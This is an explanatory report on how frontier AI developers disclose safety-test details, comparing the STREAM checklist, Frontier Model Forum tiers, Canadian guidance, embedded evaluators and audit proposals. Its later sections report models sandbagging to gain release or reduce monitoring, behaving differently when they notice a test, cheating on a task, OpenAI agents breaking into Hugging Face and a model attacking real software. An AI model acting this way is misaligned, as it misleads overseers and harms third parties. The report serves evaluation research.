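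Testers also withhold questions from developers so that models aren't trained on them. Canada's AI safety institute, in guidance published by the government department ISED, recommends keeping part of a test private and comparing models' scores on the private and public parts. The private part may have to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

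A report should give the reason for each omission so that readers can judge whether the developer chose a sensible remedy. The right recipient for withheld information depends on why it was withheld. A rival AI company with a good biosecurity team could help assess an information hazard, but a developer would not want to send it a trade secret.

### How STREAM handles sensitive details

McCaslin and colleagues did not want developers to lose marks on STREAM for protecting sensitive information. A developer can omit a detail without penalty if it takes these steps:

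1. It gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute.
2. It confirms in the model report that it has shared this specific information.
3. It includes an attestation, which is a statement from the independent party about the withheld information.

The exception covers proprietary methods as well as hazards. Developers may use it for any criterion if they reasonably believe that publishing the information would be against the public interest.

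This arrangement is good for readers because a developer can't get the marks just by writing "confidential". But McCaslin and colleagues ask only for an attestation "relevant to this information", and a one-line confirmation of receipt might satisfy that wording.

STREAM also lets developers black out major parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The paper's invented sample omits names and technical steps but keeps the structure of the question. It includes labels giving the approximate length of the longest gaps and a note that the question is at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty. Readers can tell that the model had to write a long technical answer and that the question was typical of the test, but they can't check whether the answer was correct.

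### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biology tests by how widely evaluators should share it.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, type of test, models tested, a redacted example, main results, limitations |
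| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for guarding against the risk, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test questions |

The Forum wants information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. Besides information hazards, it worries about attention hazards, where a report could alert people to a way of misusing AI even if it contains no instructions. The brief presents the tiers mainly as a precaution against such harms, but it also cites proprietary concerns as a reason to restrict training data and custom tests.

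For many kinds of information, the tier can depend on the results. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

Withholding test details when a model proves dangerous is sensible if the details are hazardous, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. It can also help attackers, who would know which model to try if a developer published its full methods for five models and only a risk level for the sixth. Developers could avoid this by deciding before a test which details they will publish whatever the result, and withholding only the specific findings that turn out to be hazardous.

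Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum did not find enough consensus for this and put elicitation in the middle tier. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. The brief doesn't give the number of experts on each side.

### The Canadian guidance

In the Canadian guidance, ISED advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to withhold information only by deliberate decision. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and developers who need to know about a weakness to fix it.

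The guidance lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial tests that could help attackers, and questions that could end up in training data. Trade secrets are not on the list, perhaps because the guidance addresses all evaluators and many of them have no product to protect. A developer could not use this list to justify withholding a prompt just because a competitor might copy it.

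ISED also explains what to publish in place of a hazardous dataset. Evaluators should describe how they created and validated it, and provide summary information and possibly some made-up examples. They should consider what readers could infer from the details they publish, since several individually harmless details may together reveal a method of attack.

### One biology test under the three approaches

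Suppose a developer tests whether its model can find mistakes in biology experiments. It uses a version without safeguards, lets the model search the scientific literature and allows ten attempts at each question. Staff spend 120 hours improving the prompts. They also train a copy on extra biology material to see how much its score rises. Along the way, they discover a wording that gets the version intended for release to answer questions it should refuse.

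| Elicitation detail | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of tool, number of attempts and computing budget | Public | Public in general terms | Public |
| Exact prompts and supporting software | Public, or withheld with an attestation | Trusted networks | Public, unless they could help an attacker |
| Contents of the extra training material | Withheld with an attestation if sensitive | Private | No specific rule, but hazardous data goes only to vetted recipients |
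| Wording that gets past the safeguards | Withheld with an attestation | Private, at least until the developer fixes the problem or a set time passes | Developer and trusted institutions |

All three approaches would keep the dangerous wording out of the public report and let readers know roughly how hard the developer tried. They differ most on the prompts. If these mainly tell the model to work step by step and check its answers, they are unlikely to help an attacker much, so the Canadian guidance would require the developer to publish them. STREAM would let the developer withhold them with an attestation, and the Forum's tiers would let the developer share them only with a trusted network.

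The public report might read:

> We tested a version without safeguards that could search the scientific literature and had ten attempts at each question. Staff spent 120 hours improving the prompts, which we withhold as a trade secret. We also withhold the contents of our extra training material and one method of bypassing the safeguards, as information hazards. A government AI institute received all three in full, and its statement follows.

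Readers could compare 120 hours and ten attempts with the effort a determined attacker might make. The institute's statement would need to address whether staff used those hours well, because readers could not tell that themselves.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

The assessor's access limits how reliable an attestation can be. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that gave outsiders more access usually did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public.

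*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced a much closer arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Evaluators who work inside a company this way are often called embedded evaluators.

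Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified if it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason not to label an embarrassing finding a trade secret.

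Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

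SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review. STREAM's attestations would also cover chemical and biological weapons. If a company can block an attestation, readers may see only the favourable ones.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One of the two people said the negotiators had also discussed having company staff observe the evaluators' work to stop evaluators from taking secrets to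 competitors.

### A report with most of its evidence redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove under a redaction right. METR spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

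METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't work out for themselves whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 3. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

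Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

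Under that second argument, a trade secret counts as an information hazard. The argument may be correct in this case, but a company could use it to withhold almost any detail that makes AI development more efficient. McCandlish called the decision a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing. A reasonable remedy would be to have an outside party with no stake in the company review such redactions after a fixed period and recommend which ones to lift.

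METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders could not have found this without METR's access.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organizations can receive model snapshots, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI reserved the right in its announcement to redact confidential information and request publication delays.

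The terms differ between assessors, and Mowshowitz collects many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, because it works mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

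Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in writing. Apollo calls this confirmation an attestation, but the roles are the reverse of those in STREAM, because the company vouches for information that the outsider wants to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff skipped a safety check. If no document records this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

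Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics replied that the agreements fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

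Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism. For instance, METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed.

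### Audits or open evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can never be enough, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and most readers would need an expert to interpret them anyway. Investors, similarly, rely on auditors to inspect a company's invoices. They propose similar audits for frontier AI companies, in which independent experts use non-public information to check safety and security claims.

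Audits vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the audit provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about particular systems, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for all frontier AI |
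| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and closer checks of systems and organisation | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the two levels that are currently feasible, auditors can't rule out that a company has seriously deceived them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to give full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. They call for a body to oversee the auditors and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could do such audits, although the paper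 notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, is concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

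Cotra gives three reasons for this openness. Competing companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make private exchanges hard. Outside scientists could help develop safety standards, and would have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent, and this would make it harder for companies to hire lenient ones.

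Whether an auditor's verdict can replace published evidence depends on how settled the question is. An accountant can certify a company's revenue because accountants have rules for counting it. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a model scored 62% on a biology test with certain prompts, and readers would lose little by not seeing the prompts. But two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether a model is unlikely to escape human control, and readers who see only the verdict couldn't tell which auditor is right.

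METR's report on Anthropic supports Cotra on this point. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. The report also shows the weakness of Cotra's proposal, since METR wanted to publish the evidence but Anthropic had the right to stop it. Cotra accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code METR used in its analysis.

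The argument for open evidence is also weaker for biological weapons, because publishing the evidence can be dangerous. A practical approach would be to use attestations for specific facts about hazardous tests and to press for open evidence when the conclusion depends on judgement.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation should state exactly what the independent party did, since that may be anything from opening a file to repeating the whole test. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR listed the kinds of non-public evidence it had received: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It also tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this evidence.

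A Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessments distinguishes three ways to confirm a developer's work. Each misses different errors, and a confirmation of receipt proves less than any of them.

| What the independent party did | What this supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Received the withheld details | The details exist and someone outside the company holds them | They may be incomplete, or describe poor work |
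| Reviewed the method | The test was a reasonable way to measure the capability | Staff may have made mistakes when they ran it |
| Repeated the test | The score was not a fluke or an error | The test may measure the wrong capability |
| Reviewed the whole safety argument | The conclusion follows from the documents | The documents may not match what the company does |

In the biology example, a useful attestation would state that the institute received all the prompts, repeated 50 of the questions and got a similar score. It would also state whether the institute's own prompts produced a higher score. If the institute had only read the prompts, it could not vouch for the score.

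Like a STREAM grade, an attestation can mislead if the developer leaves out a test. The independent party should therefore state whether it could search for evidence itself or saw only what the developer chose to provide.

Too little time can have a similar effect. According to Mother Jones, three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, so readers could discount the findings accordingly.

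The independent party may also be too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it has received model access and free usage from the companies it assesses.

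These objections matter less for a narrow attestation than for METR's wider role. An evaluator needs honesty and skill to confirm, for example, that a set of prompts is complete, but does not need the power to stop a release. The objections are more serious when a conclusion depends on judgement, because a friendly evaluator can favour the company without stating anything false.

Sharing secrets with an outsider also gives attackers another place to steal them from. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to the nonprofit's account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A developer sharing a real information hazard should choose a recipient that can keep it secure, which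 may rule out some of the most independent candidates.

A developer could approach several independent parties and print only the most favourable statement. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. For attestations, a checklist could require the developer to name the independent party before testing begins and to print its statement whatever it contains. If the party declined to attest, the developer would have to disclose that in the report.

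## Reporting on systems that change quickly

An attestation, like a test score, describes a model as it was when somebody examined it. By the time anyone reads the report, the developer may have trained the model further or given it new tools. Developers can therefore tie each result to a version and date, and test again after important changes. Checklists also go out of date, because their authors can't foresee every new kind of model or test, and only the groups that maintain the checklists can fix this.

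### Tying a result to one system

A product name doesn't identify a model for long. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers three chatbots gave to the same 12 questions about thyroid patients, asked with the same prompt 11 months apart. ChatGPT changed its answer to four questions, Copilot to five and Gemini to seven. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but Gemini had moved from version 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro in the meantime. A reader who knew only that "Gemini" had recommended an operation could not tell which model gave the advice.

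Even a model's full name can cover several snapshots. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI reported tests of a newer snapshot on two simulated computer networks that models try to break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer snapshot got through one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

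To tie a result to one system, a report needs to give:

- the snapshot, with an identifier or timestamp
- the dates of the test
- the active safeguards, and any attempts to get past them
- the tools, supporting software and computing limits
- the estimated difference between the tested and the released version

STREAM has criteria for all of these except the test dates, which matter most when outsiders test a model through the company's servers.

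The estimated difference between the two versions is the hardest item to provide, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that no established method exists. They accept a comparison of both versions on a benchmark that is still hard enough to distinguish them, an account of the extra training and its likely effects, or a brief qualitative description. Under the last option, a developer could probably get credit for writing "we expect only minor differences", which readers can't check.

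An early snapshot can be stronger than the released model. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A model can also score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests on which OpenAI's o1 did so, perhaps because the training that removes refusals can damage other abilities. A developer therefore has to estimate whether the tested version is stronger or weaker than the released one, and by how much.

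### Forecasts and time to interpret the results

A model can become more useful to an attacker without changing, because people find better prompts and build better tools. STREAM therefore requires developers to forecast how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months and how that would affect its risk level. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. For full credit, the developer must explain the forecast and tentatively predict when a model in the same family might reach an important danger threshold.

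In STREAM's invented example, the developer expects users to achieve about 1.3 times the current performance on most chemical and biological tasks within three to four months. This forecast is unclear because the factor can't apply to high scores. A score of 47% would rise to 61%, but a score of 80% would rise above 100%. Forecasting the score on a named test would be clearer.

Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Shah reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' performance on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, and later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over six months, the first estimate implies about 1.7-fold growth and the second about 2.4-fold. STREAM does not require developers to revisit old forecasts, but a further criterion could require each new model report to compare the previous forecast with what happened.

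Another criterion covers how long the company's safety staff had to interpret the results before release. A developer gets partial credit for making some statement about this and full credit for giving a rough figure. There is no minimum, so a company that allowed one afternoon could get full credit by reporting it. Such disclosures would be informative, because McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases for which staff had only hours or days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators still under pressure from the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power.

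The time a developer reports for reviewing results before release depends on which dates it counts. In STREAM's example, the developer finished its tests by 23 December, discussed the results from 1 to 15 January and released the model on 25 January. It could report two weeks, counting only the discussion, or nearly five, counting from the end of testing to release. Giving the dates, as the example does, avoids the ambiguity.

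### One test, a release and a new tool

Suppose a developer tests snapshot A of a new model on 1 March, using 400 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The snapshot has no tools and no safeguards. The developer announced beforehand that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level help. Snapshot A scores 48%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The developer then trains the model further and releases snapshot B on 12 April, six weeks after the test. It doesn't repeat the troubleshooting test, but B scores five points higher than A on another biology benchmark. The developer also tests B's filters, which block 97% of hazardous requests. On 10 May, it lets the released model search scientific papers.

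| Claim in the report | On 12 April, at release | On 10 May, with the search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A scored 48% without tools | True | True |
| The model scores below 60%, which rules out expert-level help | Probably true, based on an estimate of about 53% | Unsupported until the developer tests the model with search |
| The filters block 97% of hazardous requests | True of snapshot B on the requests tested | Unsupported for requests that use search |
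| The overall risk is low | Reasonable if the estimate is right | In need of review |

The claim about snapshot A will always be true, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the model can do in May. The claim about the 60% threshold matters more, but it could become false much more easily. It still holds after the release only if a five-point gain on one benchmark means a similar gain on the other. After that, seven more points from the search tool would bring the score to the threshold.

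The filters may also work less well when the model can search. A user could give the model the title of a hazardous paper and ask for a summary, without using any of the words the filters detect.

If the developer had already planned the search tool in April, it could have tested snapshot B with search before release. At the least, it should have included the tool in its forecast, since STREAM's forecasts cover new tools as well as better prompts.

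The developer might also report that its staff had six weeks to consider the results. This would be true for snapshot A, but the test of B's filters may have ended three days before release. A report should give the dates of each test that supports the decision.

### When to test again

STREAM does not require developers to state what would make them repeat a test. The audit card has an entry for when findings expire, but a date alone would not have helped in the example, where the important change came after four weeks.

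Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for testing AI systems that give dietary advice in *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*. They base it on their own reading of the literature and state that it is not a consensus guideline. Under this framework, developers decide in advance which isolated changes require only a partial retest. Changes to the model, its autonomy or the people it serves require developers to repeat the affected stages or the whole evaluation. After a serious safety failure, developers restrict the use in question, look for the cause and test again.

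Developers of frontier models could publish a similar list with each model report:

| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Further training | Compare both versions on the main danger tests |
| A new tool or a larger computing budget | Repeat the tests on which it could raise the score |
| A change to the filters | Repeat the tests of the safeguards |
| A newly discovered way past the safeguards | Repeat the tests of the safeguards and review the risk level |
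| A serious incident | Investigate, then review every claim that the incident calls into question |
| An error in the report | Correct it, with the date and the old wording |

Many small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a retest, which is the same ratchet effect that occurs in comparisons with older models. Each update should therefore be compared with the last fully tested version, not with the previous update.

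Reports that describe only changes create a similar risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented its assessment of misalignment risk for Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes to an earlier argument. The company judged that the new model's abilities weakened some of the supporting claims, but not enough to alter its conclusions. Mowshowitz considers this format more or less unavoidable when releases are so frequent, but fears that a company could dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. A full assessment at fixed intervals would guard against this.

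Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly serves this purpose. It covers several models in one document, including some the company had not released, and has a section on the dates that such reports cover. Readers still have to combine it with the model reports published since then.

Calendar deadlines for updating reports are useful even if a developer hasn't changed its model, because outsiders may have found better ways to use it. Some voluntary schemes have an annual cycle. IT-Online reports that the OECD invites companies to update their submissions to its AI reporting framework every year. A year between updates is too long for a frontier model, which may have had several successors by then.

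### How checklists fall behind

The people who write checklists work more slowly than the companies they want to influence. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, Google would release about seven models during a three-month Delphi study, such as the study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues.

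Publishing a reporting standard can take longer than voting on it. The TRIPOD-LLM survey opened on 1 March 2024, and the last consensus session was held on 24 April, less than eight weeks later. The journal article came out in January 2025, more than eight months after that session. A group would avoid most of this delay by publishing its checklist online as soon as it agreed on the text.

A new model doesn't usually make a checklist obsolete. For example, the item "State the exact snapshot tested" applied equally well to all four of Google's models. Items become outdated when models acquire abilities that the checklist's writers didn't expect, or when a type of test stops being informative.

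A test can be outdated before it is first used. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated attack on a company's network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Once models pass the hardest test available, readers need a different reporting item that covers how much further the models might have gone.

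### Test awareness as a missing item

A clearer gap is that none of the 28 criteria in STREAM version 1 covers a model's awareness that it is being tested. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The omission was easier to defend in 2025, because STREAM covers tests of ability rather than behaviour. If a model knows how to grow a virus, recognising that a question is part of a test usually makes little difference to its answer. But a model could do badly on purpose. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model might do this to improve its chances of being released or to reduce monitoring. A low score on a biology benchmark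 would then be misleading, and STREAM would not require the developer to discuss that possibility.

It is also hard to predict whether a model's awareness of being tested will improve or worsen its results. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 23% of real cases.

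The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed that they were being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. The test runs matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

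A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1, released shortly before, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task designed to tempt models into cheating. Still, they suggest that a developer can't assume a new model will react to tests the way its predecessor did.

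A report therefore needs to state how much noticing the test changed a model's behaviour, and in which direction, as well as how often the model noticed. Another forum user, cheema (2026), argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated an awareness of being tested that influenced one of its choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

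The figures of 43% and 96% also show why a report has to define what it counts. UK AISI counted cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted only those where awareness seemed to affect a choice. The two organisations also used different tests, so the figures don't contradict each other.

A suitable item might read: "State how often the model appeared to recognise the test, how you measured this, and how its behaviour changed when you made the test more or less obvious." Developers would have to answer it again for every model because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains, a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

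The item should not give developers an excuse to dismiss bad results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that attacked real people's software during a test, often after reasoning on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning indicates it believes it is in a simulation.

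### Living guidelines

The organisers of a living guideline could add such an item without starting again. They revise the guideline on a schedule or when specified conditions are met, and users follow the latest version. McCaslin and colleagues set neither a date nor a condition for updating STREAM.

TRIPOD-LLM has a detailed plan for updates:

1. Anyone can comment through the guideline's websites or its public code repository, for example to propose an item or report an ambiguous one.
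2. An expert panel meets every three months, after its members have read the latest research.
3. The panel can leave each item as it is, change it, merge it with others, split it or retire it. It can do the same with the categories of study design and task.
4. The steering group revises the text and sends it to the panel for approval.
5. The organisers announce the new version online and email journal editors so that they can update their instructions to authors.

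Panel members can also call an extra review after a major unexpected change. At each meeting, they check for gaps in the panel's expertise and recruit new members to fill them.

This plan is quick enough to keep up with most changes in AI. But it doesn't include another survey, so a small panel could eventually replace much of the list that the original 26 respondents rated. Readers would then need to know which items came from the panel alone.

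A short Delphi process could preserve wider support for new items. Suppose the maintainers of a safety checklist keep a standing panel of 40 people and send them only the item on test awareness. The panellists rate it and comment in the first week, the organisers revise the wording in the second, and the panellists read the comments and rate it again in the third. Rating fewer items is a better way to save time than using a single round, as TRIPOD-LLM did, because a second rating shows whether panellists still support the item after reading the objections.

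Members of a standing panel may tire of frequent requests, so the maintainers could replace a third of the panel each year and publish the response rate for every vote.

Maintainers can also limit revisions by dividing the checklist into a stable core and replaceable modules. The core would hold items that apply to any safety test, such as the model snapshot, the dates, the safeguards and the uncertainty of the score. Separate modules would cover biology benchmarks, tests in which models work on a computer, and tests of behaviour. An item on test awareness could start in the behaviour module and move to the core if it proved important for other tests. TRIPOD-LLM already has modules for different research designs and tasks, though they share one updating process.

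Version numbers would then have to identify both parts. A model report might state that it follows "core 2.0, biology module 3.1". TRIPOD-LLM's plan doesn't count rewording for clarity as a modification. But even small edits should get a new number, because they can change how graders interpret an item.

### What frequent revision costs

Each revision of a reporting standard makes it harder to compare reports over time. Suppose a developer's report satisfies 15 of the 20 items in version 1 of a checklist, or 75%. Version 2 adds five items. If the developer's next report contains the same kinds of information, it satisfies 15 of 25 items, or 60%. A journalist could report that the developer had become less transparent, even though only the checklist had changed.

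Merging or splitting items has a similar effect. If the maintainers split an item on safeguards in two, a developer that reports nothing about safeguards loses two points instead of one. Retiring an item that most companies fail would raise most grades even if the reports did not improve.

Frequent changes to a reporting standard also create work for developers, who have to collect much of the information while a test is running. If a new requirement appears a week before release, a company can't reconstruct how its model would have reacted to a less obvious test. Maintainers should announce changes before they take effect. Developers should follow the version in force when testing began, so that they can't choose whichever version makes their report look best.

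A stable core solves part of the comparison problem, since graders can track it separately from the modules. To solve the rest, they could grade the same reports under both the old and new versions. If those reports score 75% under the old version and 60% under the new one, the change of version alone accounts for the 15-point drop.

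## Whether reports follow the checklists, and what makes them

Medical journals can make authors complete a checklist, but AI companies publish their own model reports without needing an editor's approval. Two studies of what companies and other testers disclose found large gaps, some of which a developer could fill by copying a competitor's disclosure practices. Several governments now mandate some disclosure, though California and New York require much less detail than the checklists do.

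### Three model reports graded with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the grades show what they disclosed of their own accord, not how well they followed the checklist. Three researchers agreed on the grades, sent them with their reasons to each company's safety team, and considered any objections before finalising them.

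| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on mistakes in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long biology questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The researchers also recorded the best grade that any report achieved on each criterion. These best grades showed 16 of 23 criteria at least partly satisfied, including eight fully satisfied. (The total is 23 rather than 28 probably because some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to one another.) A developer that matched the best grade on every criterion would have done much better than any of the three companies did.

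For example, the three reports give different details about SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Each company left out something that a competitor had published, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the omissions.

Some of the missing details were already public. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. The researchers found human experts' scores in other publications and added them to the company's chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison overstates the model's performance relative to the experts on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version.

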